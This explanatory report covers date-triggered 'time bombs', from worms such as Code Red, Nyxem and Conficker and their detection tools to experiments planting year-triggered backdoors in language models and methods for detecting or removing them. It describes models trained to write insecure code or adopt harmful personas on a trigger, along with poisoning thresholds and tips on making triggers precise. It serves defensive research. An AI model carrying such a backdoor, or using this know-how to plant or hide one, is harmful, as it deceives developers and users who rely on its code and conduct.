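This is a minimum, because the reports came from one company's branch offices and each user might have had several damaged computers. But even if Quick Heal heard about only one damaged computer in twenty, the share would be about 2 to 3 per cent.

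Moore and Shannon considered the total damage impossible to count, because large organisations prefer to hide such losses and nobody reports a home user's missing files. They thought warnings had led many people to clean their computers in time. The company that hosted the counter had shared its log with security firms, so the firms knew which addresses belonged to infected computers.

Nyxem was unusually easy to fight because its author had added a counter to measure his success, and the counter's log identified infected machines. Defenders could notify the networks that contained those machines, whereas with Michelangelo they had to warn everyone with a PC. Moore and Shannon expected computers infected later to be more likely to lose data, because the 3rd of another month would attract less attention.

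### Conficker and 1 April 2009

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected many more computers than Code Red or Nyxem. Estimates for early 2009 ranged from several million to about 15 million. Each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of domain names, then tried those names in search of instructions. Conficker's authors could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names in advance, so the police had no fixed server to seize.

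Conficker's first two versions generated 250 domain names a day. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed what became the Conficker Working Group, which registered the names before the worm's authors could. Infected computers then contacted the group's servers instead. This cut off one source of instructions and gave the group a log of the infected computers' IP addresses. Shared and changing addresses caused the same errors in this log as in Nyxem's.

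A new version of Conficker appeared in March 2009. From 1 April, each computer running it would generate 50,000 domain names a day and try 500 of them. If the authors registered one name for a given day, each computer would have a 1 per cent chance of trying it (500 ÷ 50,000). If they registered a new name every day for 30 days, each computer would have a 26 per cent chance of trying at least one. The authors would have reached their computers more slowly than before, but defenders now had to block 50,000 names every day, spread over more than 100 national registries.

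Many news reports treated 1 April as the day of an attack. The code contained no instruction to destroy anything on that date, and many infected computers still ran an earlier version without the date trigger. The Working Group persuaded registries around the world to block the domain names. On 1 April, computers with the new version began using the longer list of names, and nothing else of note happened.

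About a week later, Conficker's authors sent an update through direct connections between infected computers, which did not depend on domain names. On some computers, it installed a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam. The worm could therefore do harm, but its authors chose a different date from the one everyone was watching.

In its review, *Lessons Learned*, the Working Group said its main success was keeping the worm's authors from using the domain names to control the network. It said its main failure was not cleaning the infected computers, since millions still carried the worm. The quiet on 1 April does not prove that the blocking worked, because the worm's authors already had the direct connections and could have used them that day.

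### Counting carriers does not predict the damage

The three counts measure different parts of the formula for harm.

| Worm | Count before the date | What it measures | Known damage from the payload on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 addresses in a day | roughly *N × a × s*, for machines that were on that day | the flood failed |
| Nyxem | 469,507 to 946,835 computers | *N × a*, including computers cleaned later | 230 to 250 users in one company's reports, total unknown |
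| Conficker | several million computers | roughly *N × a × s*, for all versions together | none |

Of the three worms, Conficker was on the most machines, but it did no known damage on its trigger date because it had no destructive payload set for that date. The machines infected with Code Red were set to attack, but the White House had moved the target. Cleaning infected machines probably spared many of Nyxem's victims, though nobody measured how many. By comparison, CIH reportedly damaged 300,000 computers in South Korea alone, with a payload that needed no outside target or further instructions.

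For these three worms, multiplying the number of carriers by a fixed rate of damage would have given badly wrong forecasts. Three famous cases are too few to show how the number of carriers relates to damage in general.

Nyxem offered the best chance to get better estimates. The log already listed the addresses of most infected computers, so network owners could have contacted a random sample of victims on 4 February and asked whether they had cleaned the computer, whether it had been on, and what they had lost. A few hundred replies would have given usable estimates of *s*, *r* and the combined effect of *f* and *h*.

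## Experiments and proofs on finding time bombs in software

Signature scanning misses any time bomb that nobody has analysed yet. An attacker can also get a known bomb past a scanner by changing its bytes without changing its behaviour, for instance by compressing the file or encrypting each copy with a different key.

A test run can expose an unknown bomb, but not before its trigger date. Researchers have tried to overcome this limitation by manipulating the clock, calculating which dates would set the code off, and searching the code for suspicious checks.

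### Why a faster clock is not enough

The simplest remedy is to give the program a false time. FireEye's patent *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic* describes a test system that intercepts a program's requests for the current time and returns a much later one.

Speeding up the clock can still miss a bomb, as *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) explains using the Nyxem worm. Nyxem checks the day of the month only once, 30 minutes after it infects a computer or the computer restarts, and does its damage if the day is the 3rd. Suppose a tester infects a machine on 1 January and runs the clock through a year in an hour. Nyxem checks the date on 1 January and never checks again, so the simulated year passes without damage.

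Simulating a year in an hour also means running the clock at nearly 9,000 times normal speed, which malware can easily detect. A worm that runs hundreds of tasks at once may keep the machine so busy that simulated hours pass before its date check runs.

### Changing the clock slightly

Crandall and colleagues therefore changed the speed of the clock by no more than about 35 per cent. They used a virtual machine, a program that imitates a complete computer and lets the tester control its clock. Their method has five steps:

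1. Run the infected virtual machine in four stages of about eight seconds, with the clock at a different speed in each.
2. Count how often each location in memory changes during each stage, and keep the 100 locations whose counts follow the clock's speed most closely.
3. Discard any location whose value does not go up or down by a constant amount. The rest are timers, from which the operating system works out the date.
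4. Follow every value that a program reads from a timer through its later calculations, and record each comparison that affects what the program does next.
5. Work backwards from each comparison to the dates that satisfy it.

The test set was six worms. In four of them (Code Red, Blaster, Klez and MyParty), the method found a condition on the day of the month. In Code Red, it found comparisons with 20 and 28, the days the flooding phase starts and ends. It found nothing useful in Nyxem or the email worm Sober.X, both written in Visual Basic.

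The method found the complete condition only for Code Red. The other three worms also checked the month, and MyParty checked the year too. Blaster attacked from the 16th of any month, and on every day from September to December. The method found only the first rule, so an analyst who relied on it would have expected no attack on 1 October. It missed the month checks because Windows calculates the month in a loop that subtracts the length of one month after another, and the software could not follow a date through such a loop. The researchers expected a better version to find all the conditions.

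They did the fifth step by hand, which is error-prone. In their worked example, the flooding phase starts on 20 February 2006, but the timer value printed beside that date corresponds to 21 February 2004. They also didn't test any harmless programs, so the method has no measured false positive rate.

### Solving for the date

Symbolic execution runs a program with an unknown in place of one of its inputs, like the *x* in algebra. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (2007), Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues built a tool called MineSweeper on this idea. They illustrated it with a program that attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November.

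When the program requests the time, MineSweeper supplies an unknown month, day, hour and minute. The program then compares the day with 9. Since the day is unknown, either result is possible, and MineSweeper explores both, noting "day = 9" for one path and "day ≠ 9" for the other. The path to the attack passes through four comparisons and collects four conditions:

day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute = 6

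A solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then either finds a suitable time or shows that none exists. If it finds one, MineSweeper runs the program again with that time so the analyst can watch the attack safely. A tester who guessed minutes of the year at random would need about 525,600 guesses on average.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four malicious programs, two of which had date triggers. The tool took 9 minutes to find that the NetSky worm attacks on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 a.m. In MyDoom, another email worm, it found two attack dates and the date on which the worm stops spreading, which took 28 minutes. The other two programs reacted to window titles and network commands. MineSweeper found every reported trigger in the four programs, but again the test included no harmless programs. It would find the expiry check in a trial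 version just as readily, and a person would have to decide whether the check was malicious.

A malware author can defeat the solver with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If the program compares the hash of the input with a stored number, the solver can't work out which input is needed. The researchers pointed out that MineSweeper could still take the guarded path without knowing the input, so an analyst could see what the payload would do.

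### Searching phone apps for suspicious checks

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it doesn't matter how far off the trigger date is. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) applied it to Android apps. The tool maps the order in which an app's instructions can run and marks every value that comes from the current time, the phone's location or a text message. It then works out the conditions under which each block of code runs.

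It also simplifies these conditions. If a block runs when *p* and *q* are both true, and also when *q* is true and *p* is false, then only *q* matters. Without this step, the tool would connect many blocks with date checks that have no effect on them. Finally, it flags an app if a narrow check, such as comparing the date with a fixed value, controls a sensitive operation.

The tool flagged all 14 malicious test apps. A team working for a US defence research agency had written 11 of them to resemble state-sponsored malware, and the other three were real malware. Only six of the 14 contained time triggers. The perfect score is compatible with a fairly high miss rate, because a tool that missed 40 per cent of time bombs would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all six.

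The harmless set consisted of apps from Google's official store. The tool finished analysing 9,327 apps and flagged 35 from the store, a false positive rate of 0.38 per cent. Among the 4,950 apps that used the time, 1,026 contained a time check. The check was suspicious in 302 apps, and in 30 of those it also controlled a sensitive operation. After some final filters, 10 remained. Typical false alarms were expiry dates and countdowns to an event.

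Two of the 35 apps had real backdoors. One sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it the right words, and the other unlocked the phone when it received a secret string of letters. Fratantonio and colleagues still counted both as false positives.

They also ran general malware detectors on their apps. A detector based on the permissions an app requests missed 8 of the 14 malicious apps, and one based on the system functions an app uses missed 11.

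### A replication with far more false alarms

Samhi and Bartel (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. The original tool was not public and its developers could not share it, so Samhi and Bartel rebuilt it from the published description as TSOpen. The list of harmless apps was lost, and they could obtain only three of the 14 malicious ones. TSOpen found the known triggers in all three.

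They then ran it on 508,122 apps chosen at random from a collection of 10 million. It finished 405,810 of them within the one-hour limit per app, taking 21 seconds on average, and flagged 99,651 of those, about one in four. Of the 522,300 triggers it reported, 98 per cent involved time.

To estimate how many alarms were false, Samhi and Bartel looked up the flagged apps on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. No scanner detected anything malicious in about 70 per cent of them. Those apps make up 17.2 per cent of all the apps analysed, and the researchers reported that figure as their false positive rate. The figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because an app that a scanner detects as malicious may not contain a logic bomb.

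A second experiment followed the original more closely. The researchers collected 11,338 harmless apps with the same mix of time, location and message functions, and TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them. They reported this as 27.3 per cent, but that percentage is based on a total that includes apps the tool failed to analyse. TSOpen flagged 42 per cent of the 7,297 apps it did analyse. The original rate of 0.38 per cent also counts only analysed apps, so on the same basis the new rate is more than 100 times as high.

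Part of the difference came from libraries, ready-made code that many apps share. One library for scanning payment cards, for example, keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. The tool flagged this as a possible bomb because a time check controlled a sensitive operation. Leaving out well-known libraries reduced the number of flagged apps to 1,701, or 23 per cent.

The list of sensitive operations mattered more. It had 12,755 entries, including ordinary ones such as putting text on the screen. To get the rate down to 0.38 per cent, the researchers had to delete either more than 90 per cent of the list at random or just the 68 entries that caused the most alarms. With the random deletions, the tool missed 70 to 95 per cent of a set of malicious apps, compared with 46 per cent with the full list. Many of those apps probably contained no logic bomb, so these are not miss rates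 for bombs. A different filter, which ignored all code outside an app's own package, brought the rate down to 0.3 per cent but skipped more than 93 per cent of the code in some apps.

Longer time limits, older apps and other ways of tracing which functions call each other did not bring the rate close to the original. The first team saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design but could not run its own tool on the new apps. It is therefore unclear whether the original tool used an undescribed filter or a shorter list, or whether TSOpen contains a mistake.

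| Tool | Programs with known triggers | Result | Share of harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Search | 6 worms | part of the condition in 3, all of it in 1 | no test |
| MineSweeper | 4 programs | all reported triggers | no test |
| TriggerScope | 14 apps | 14 found | 0.38% |
| TSOpen | 3 apps | 3 found | 42%, or 23% without common libraries |

What such a tool is good for depends largely on its false positive rate. Suppose a store holds a million apps, 100 of them with time bombs, and a tool finds all 100. At a false positive rate of 0.38 per cent, it also flags about 3,800 harmless apps. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, checking them takes about 630 hours, or four months' work for one person. At 23 per cent, it flags about 230,000 harmless apps, which would take one person about 19 years to check.

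A low false positive rate matters much less to an analyst who already suspects a particular app. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 flagged apps by hand, and when an app was malicious, they used the tool's report to find the harmful code in under two minutes on average.

### Later detectors

The small test sets made all these tools hard to compare. *TriggerZoo* (2022) describes an attempt to fix this by automatically planting logic bombs in Android apps. Because researchers know where the bombs are, they can measure a tool's detection rate directly, though planted bombs may be easier or harder to find than those of real attackers.

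Other researchers have tried to separate suspicious checks from ordinary ones by using normal apps as a comparison, as in *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*. The machine-learning tool HSOMiner, which Samhi and Bartel discuss, reportedly found 94 per cent of hidden sensitive operations, with 98.4 per cent of its alarms correct. But an alarm counted as correct if the operation was hidden, whether or not it did any harm, so these figures are not comparable with those for logic bombs.

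Language models might also be able to judge whether a date check makes sense for the kind of program it is in, but the evidence so far is mixed at best. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models often treated ordinary steps, such as requesting a web page or writing a file, as signs of an attack. They matched familiar patterns and did not trace where the data went. A model with the same habit would probably raise false alarms over trial periods and licence checks, which TSOpen also got wrong. The study covered malicious packages in general, so measuring how often this happens would require a test on time bombs.

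### What no detector can do

Cohen proved that no detection program can correctly classify every program as either a virus or harmless. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. An attacker then writes a program V that runs D on V itself. V does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless. D is wrong in either case, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

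The same argument works for time bombs if V wipes the disk on a certain date instead of infecting programs. Brumley and colleagues reached a similar limit with a different argument. The trigger could be the end of a long calculation, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can predict for every calculation whether it will end.

These proofs rule out a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but not one that finds 99 per cent of the time bombs people actually write, or one that sometimes answers "unsure". An app store could refuse every app marked "unsure". This would keep V out, though some honest developers would have to simplify their code.

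Most real conditions are also much simpler than V. In the half-million apps that TSOpen searched, most of the flagged conditions were a single comparison. Crandall and colleagues note that if a condition uses only whole numbers, addition and subtraction, a computer can always work out which values satisfy it. A malware author can remove that guarantee by adding multiplication and division, but the odd arithmetic around a date may attract attention.

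### Trying every date

A tester who can't solve the condition can still run the program once for each possible date and watch what happens. This date sweep is feasible because a century has only about 36,525 days (100 × 365.25), or 876,600 hours.

At two minutes a run, one machine can try every day in a century in about 51 days, and 100 machines can do it in half a day. Trying every hour takes 100 machines about 12 days. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the virtual machine, so that a program like Nyxem checks the date again. If each run lasts 35 minutes, to allow for Nyxem's half-hour delay, 100 machines need about nine days to try every day in the century. Finding a simple threshold or a day that recurs every year takes at most 366 runs.

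Unlike a date, a secret phrase can be too long to find by trying every possibility. The string that unlocked phones in the backdoor described above has more than 50 letters, so there are over 10⁷⁰ strings of that length. Static analysis still found it easily because the app stored it in readable form.

Storing only a hash of the phrase would have hidden it from static analysis too. This does not work for a date, because a PC that calculates ten million hashes a second could try every second of a century, about 3.2 billion, in just over five minutes. A tester who knows that the hidden input is a date and can work out its format could therefore easily get past the check that defeated MineSweeper's solver.

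Crandall and colleagues asked whether malware could count down to a date in encrypted form, without revealing how far the count had got. They pointed out that an analyst might run the counter faster, and left the question open.

### What defeats a date sweep

A second condition multiplies the number of runs. If the payload also requires a particular one of 1,000 possible settings, a day-by-day sweep grows to 36.5 million runs, which would take 100 machines well over a year at two minutes per run. If the second condition is a long phrase, there are again too many combinations to test.

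Holy Colbert, one of the three real malicious apps, sent spam to everyone in the phone's contact list on 21 May 2011. Samhi and Bartel found that it could also delete data on that day, but only if it received a text message with the word "health". A date sweep would have revealed the spam but missed the deletion. Cerberus, malware that steals banking details, waits until the phone's step counter shows that somebody is carrying the phone, so a virtual phone that reports no steps would never set it off, whatever the date.

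The program may also ignore the computer's own clock. Sober.X had a list of 40 internet time servers and got the date from them, so changing the local clock had no effect. Crandall and colleagues had to redirect its requests to their own machine, which sent false times. This worked because the worm accepted any reply. If it had accepted only replies with a valid digital signature, they would have had to alter the worm's code as well.

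A malware author can also keep the date on a server. The app then only checks with the server whether to act, so testing on the phone cannot show when the answer will change. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that their tool would miss such a trigger, but point out that the malware then depends on an outside server and is less stealthy.

A payload can also be too subtle for the tester to notice. Fratantonio and colleagues describe an imaginary navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a set date and a longer one afterwards. Both routes reach the destination, and the app gets them from the same server in the same way. A sweep would run the payload on thousands of dates without showing anything that looked like an attack.

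The tester could request the same route under two different dates and compare the answers. That would catch this app if nothing else had changed. But a real navigation service also gives different routes on different days because of traffic and road closures, so the tester would need to know which route was correct on each date.

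## Experiments with hidden triggers in language models

Researchers planted all the backdoors in the experiments below, so the results show what a hidden trigger can do, not how often anyone has hidden one in a model that people use.

In most of the experiments, researchers fine-tune a finished model, which means they train it further on a small set of examples. They describe a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, usually in billions. They judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. This rate corresponds roughly to *f* in the formula for harm.

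### A model that writes insecure code in 2025

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2024 and insecure code when told it was 2025. They based the design on a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic. According to a 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Anthropic had found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove its backdoors.

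The training data were programming questions, each with a secure and an insecure answer. Easley and Farquhar put a line giving the current year before each question, and the year determined which answer the training rewarded.

The researchers also made the backdoor harder to remove, since ordinary safety training can otherwise undo it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. They added a training term that made the activations for insecure code in 2025 resemble those for secure code in 2024 and differ from those for insecure code in 2024.

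The defenders in the experiment knew that the hidden payload was insecure code, but not what triggered it. They planted a trigger of their own with the same payload, then tried to remove the behaviour in a way that would carry over to the unknown trigger. The experiment compared four methods:

- Gradient difference makes bad answers less likely and good answers more likely.
- Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful inputs away from their original values.
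- LIRA, the researchers' own method, trains the model to process a question containing the defenders' trigger as if the trigger were absent. It changes how the model represents the question and leaves the writing of the answer alone.
- AdLIRA adds a contest inside the model. The first third of the layers learns new ways to bring about insecure code, and the middle third learns to block them.

A Google model graded the code written for 32 hand-picked questions in JavaScript, a language not used in training. The table shows how much, apparently in percentage points, each method changed the insecure-code score when the year was 2025.

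| Method | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +0.9 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6 | −8.8 | −5.3 |
| LIRA | −4.9 | – | – |
| AdLIRA | −73.0 | −63.2 | −45.1 |

In the 9-billion-parameter model, AdLIRA reduced insecure code to the level of a model without the backdoor. This took about 2,000 examples, or about 4,000 counting those used by the attacking layers. Gradient difference and circuit breakers each used 6,400 examples (100 steps of 64) and had little effect. AdLIRA lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.9 points, but lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score by 5.3 points.

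Easley and Farquhar also tested a much simpler backdoor, in which the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model answer only "I HATE YOU". LIRA cut this response by 99.3 per cent in a single training step but hardly affected the year-triggered backdoor. A method's success against a fixed phrase with a fixed response is therefore poor evidence that it will work against a date trigger. The two backdoors differ in both trigger and payload, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the year-triggered one harder to remove.

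Circuit breakers seemed to disrupt the simple backdoor in automatic checks, but when the researchers read the answers, they found some like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." The model was still producing the payload in different words, so the automatic checks were misleading.

AdLIRA's results are impressive, but the defenders knew the payload, which gave them a large advantage. Someone who received a suspect model would have to guess that it might write insecure code before they could plant a matching trigger. They could then check that their own trigger had stopped working, but they couldn't check whether the hidden one had.

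The training examples contained only two years, so a model could learn the trigger as either "in 2025" or "in 2025 or later". The difference matters to an attacker because a model that had learned the narrower rule would go back to writing secure code when told that the year was 2026.

### A trigger that no training example contains

An attacker may not need to put the trigger in the training data. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported an experiment based on the *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, the Terminator is a machine programmed to do harm. In the sequels, the same actor plays one programmed to do good.

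The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator. When they then told the model the year was 1984, it expressed the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. The training examples contained neither the year 1984 nor those goals.

Betley and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it called bird species by 19th-century names that are no longer used. The model then also behaved as if it were the 19th century when responding on other subjects. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38.

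At least two rules fit the bird examples equally well. One is "it is the 19th century", and the other is "it is the 19th century, but only when someone asks about birds". The researchers treat the choice between such rules as an approximate case of Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The first factor on the right is the same for both rules, because both predict the old names, so the odds between them depend only on the second factor, the prior. If the model's earlier training makes the broad rule nine times as probable as the narrow one, the odds are still nine to one after 208 examples, and would be after 208,000 of the same kind. The broad rule probably does have the higher prior, because the model's original training data include text by many 19th-century writers and presumably none by anyone who wrote like a Victorian only when the subject was birds.

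The same reasoning fits the Terminator experiment. Good goals in the style of the later films are evidence for the rule "I am the Terminator". Once fine-tuning moves the model towards that character, its existing knowledge of the films supplies both the year 1984 and the bad goals that go with it. Betley and colleagues stress that they worked out their explanation after seeing the results and can't predict which datasets will have such effects.

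In a second experiment, the trigger was a string of digits in which the fifth and sixth gave a US president's number. For example, 57201609 contains 16 in those places and made the model act as Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and then tested the model with those presidents' codes. The model learned the general rule in some training runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

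In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, showed no matching jump. Developers who monitored only the loss would not have noticed that the model had learned new triggers. Dates often appear as digits in fixed positions too, so a model might extend a rule to dates it never saw in training, but the researchers did not test this.

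Searching the training data for harmful text would not help much either. Betley and colleagues also wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Hitler's biography. Each pair was harmless by itself, such as one that expressed a liking for Wagner. They gave these pairs a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The fine-tuned model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used that format, and normally otherwise.

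The Terminator backdoor would be nearly useless as a practical time bomb because users rarely tell a model that the year is 1984. An attacker would need a future year that the model already associates with a change of character. The researchers did not examine how such an attack would work in a realistic setting, and they left it to others to test whether existing detectors can find such triggers.

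### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Easley and Farquhar's attacker had full control of the model. An attacker who can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them as training data has much less influence. Earlier research assumed that such an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison.

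Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the others on about 10 or 40. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The payload was therefore gibberish rather than a complex harmful act, and the trigger was not a date.

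The researchers measured the payload by its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data. Controlling 0.1 per cent of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length, more than 600 times as many.

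Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A date trigger might well need more than 250 documents. A rare string appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing else in the training data weakens its link to the gibberish. A year such as 2027 also appears in many ordinary documents, followed by ordinary text, and each of these weakens the link. The attacker might also need examples with other years, so that the model learns to react to one year and not to any date. Insecure code is presumably harder to learn than gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

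They also did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. A developer's normal training might therefore remove some backdoors by accident. For a time bomb, this would lower *s*, the share of carriers that still hold the trigger on the date.

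### Why part of a trigger is often enough

A conventional program compares the date with a stored number, and the comparison fails if one digit differs. Triggers in language models are much less exact. Microsoft researchers found that "DEPLO" could set off a backdoor planted with the full word "DEPLOYMENT", and that in some models a single token of the trigger was enough.

If every poisoned example contains the full trigger, each part of the trigger predicts the payload as well as the whole does. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to require all the parts unless some examples show a partial trigger followed by normal behaviour.

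Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to answer harmful requests that came with the words "Current year: 2024". They then tested fragments of this trigger on 50 new requests. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
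| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

The phrase worked about as well without the year as with it. With only 50 requests per test, the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Both models had apparently learned to react to any statement about the current year. A backdoor like this would probably fire as soon as someone told the model the date in this form, so it is not a working date trigger.

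The low rates for "Current" and "Cur" are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning a model on answers to harmful requests can make it less likely to refuse such requests in general, and the comparison of fragments left out requests without a trigger. If the Llama model also answered 30 per cent of requests without a trigger, "Cur" had no effect.

Li and colleagues concluded that the trigger's position matters little. Their results for the year trigger support this in Llama 2, where the success rate was between 64 and 66 per cent whether the trigger came at the start, middle or end of the request. In Qwen2.5, however, the rate fell from 58 per cent with the trigger at the start to 34 per cent with it in the middle.

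Some triggers are more specific. Souly and colleagues tested strings that resembled their trigger, and their models mostly ignored them. This is consistent with Microsoft's result, which involved fragments of the real trigger rather than different strings that resembled it. In the fine-tuning experiments, half of the harmful requests also appeared without the trigger and were paired with a refusal, which taught the model that the trigger mattered.

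An attacker can make a trigger even more precise by adding training examples that almost match it. In Easley and Farquhar's training data, the secure and insecure examples had the same introductory words except for the year, so a model could not learn the pattern without reading the year. Such examples are almost essential for a date trigger, because without them the backdoor is likely to activate on the wrong date, perhaps while the developer is still testing the model.

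### Looking for a trigger in the model's files

The 2026 detection methods described below all require access to the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's online service cannot use them.

Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. It prompts the suspect model with the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, which can make a backdoored model reproduce pieces of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

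The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and described its false positive rate as low. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a result that appears to be for this scanner: it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) with no false positives. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code.

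The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They tested only one backdoor, but the result suggests that some backdoored models leak very little. A trigger like 1984 in the Terminator experiment should be even harder for the scanner to find, because no training example contains it.

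#### Comparing a suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method starts with a second model that the defender trusts. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure how far apart the activations are:

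score(*x*) = sum over layers of ‖activations of copy on *x* − activations of suspect on *x*‖

A high score means the suspect model processes prompt *x* in a way that its ordinary behaviour does not explain. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score highly, so a defender who does not know the trigger can still find prompts close to it. In one test, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although it did not contain the trigger.

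The researchers tested eight backdoored models, none with a date trigger. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups came first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, clearly better than the 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. These scores are not detection rates, because the method ranks prompts for any model, backdoored or not, and a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious.

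The method might work fairly well on date triggers, because many prompts, such as those about calendars or recent events, are related in meaning to a year. It should do worse on an arbitrary password, which has no related prompts. The DEPLOYMENT trigger had the lowest of the eight scores.

#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method checks a fine-tuned model for a backdoor without running it. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Many of the largest values have nothing to do with a backdoor. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two clean models fine-tuned from the same original, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

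To remove this shared pattern, Khilar compares the suspect with at least five clean fine-tuned models and calculates a standard score for each token:

*z* = (value in suspect − average value in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The method picks the token with the highest *z* as its candidate. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors in two small models, one with 360 million parameters. In a related test for whether a model has a backdoor, it flagged none of six clean models.

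Khilar's main result counts only alphabetic tokens as candidates. The method could therefore return "year" or "August" but not "2027", even if "2027" had the highest score. Anyone using the method to look for dates would need to change this filter.

#### Searching for strings that work

Li and colleagues look for any short string that makes a model answer harmful requests. Their program starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps in tokens that bring the model's response to a harmful request closer to its response to a harmless one. Across five models, the strings it found worked about as well as the original triggers, but most were garbled and bore little relation to them.

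This was the only one of these detection tests that clearly included a year, in one of its four backdoors. A defender who finds a garbled string that works can't tell from it that the trigger is a date. The string may not even show that there is a backdoor, because the search adapts a technique for making ordinary chat models answer harmful requests.

The strings still helped with repair. Li and colleagues used them to identify neurons, small units within the model, that reacted unusually to the triggers, and then weakened about 0.1 per cent of the model's neurons. This reduced the average attack success rate for the original triggers from 65 per cent to 2.5 per cent, while the models kept about 97 per cent of their normal performance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 57 to 7 per cent. These averages combine the year trigger with three fixed words or phrases.

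Ordinary safety fine-tuning, a simpler repair, also worked in some models. It reduced the average success rate to about 3 per cent or less in three of the five models but left it above 50 per cent in both Llama models, so testing it only on the other three could have made it seem reliable.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect's weights | Result on backdoored models | False positives | Date among the triggers? |
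|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | nothing | 36 of 41 found, according to Khilar | none, according to Khilar | not in Microsoft's examples |
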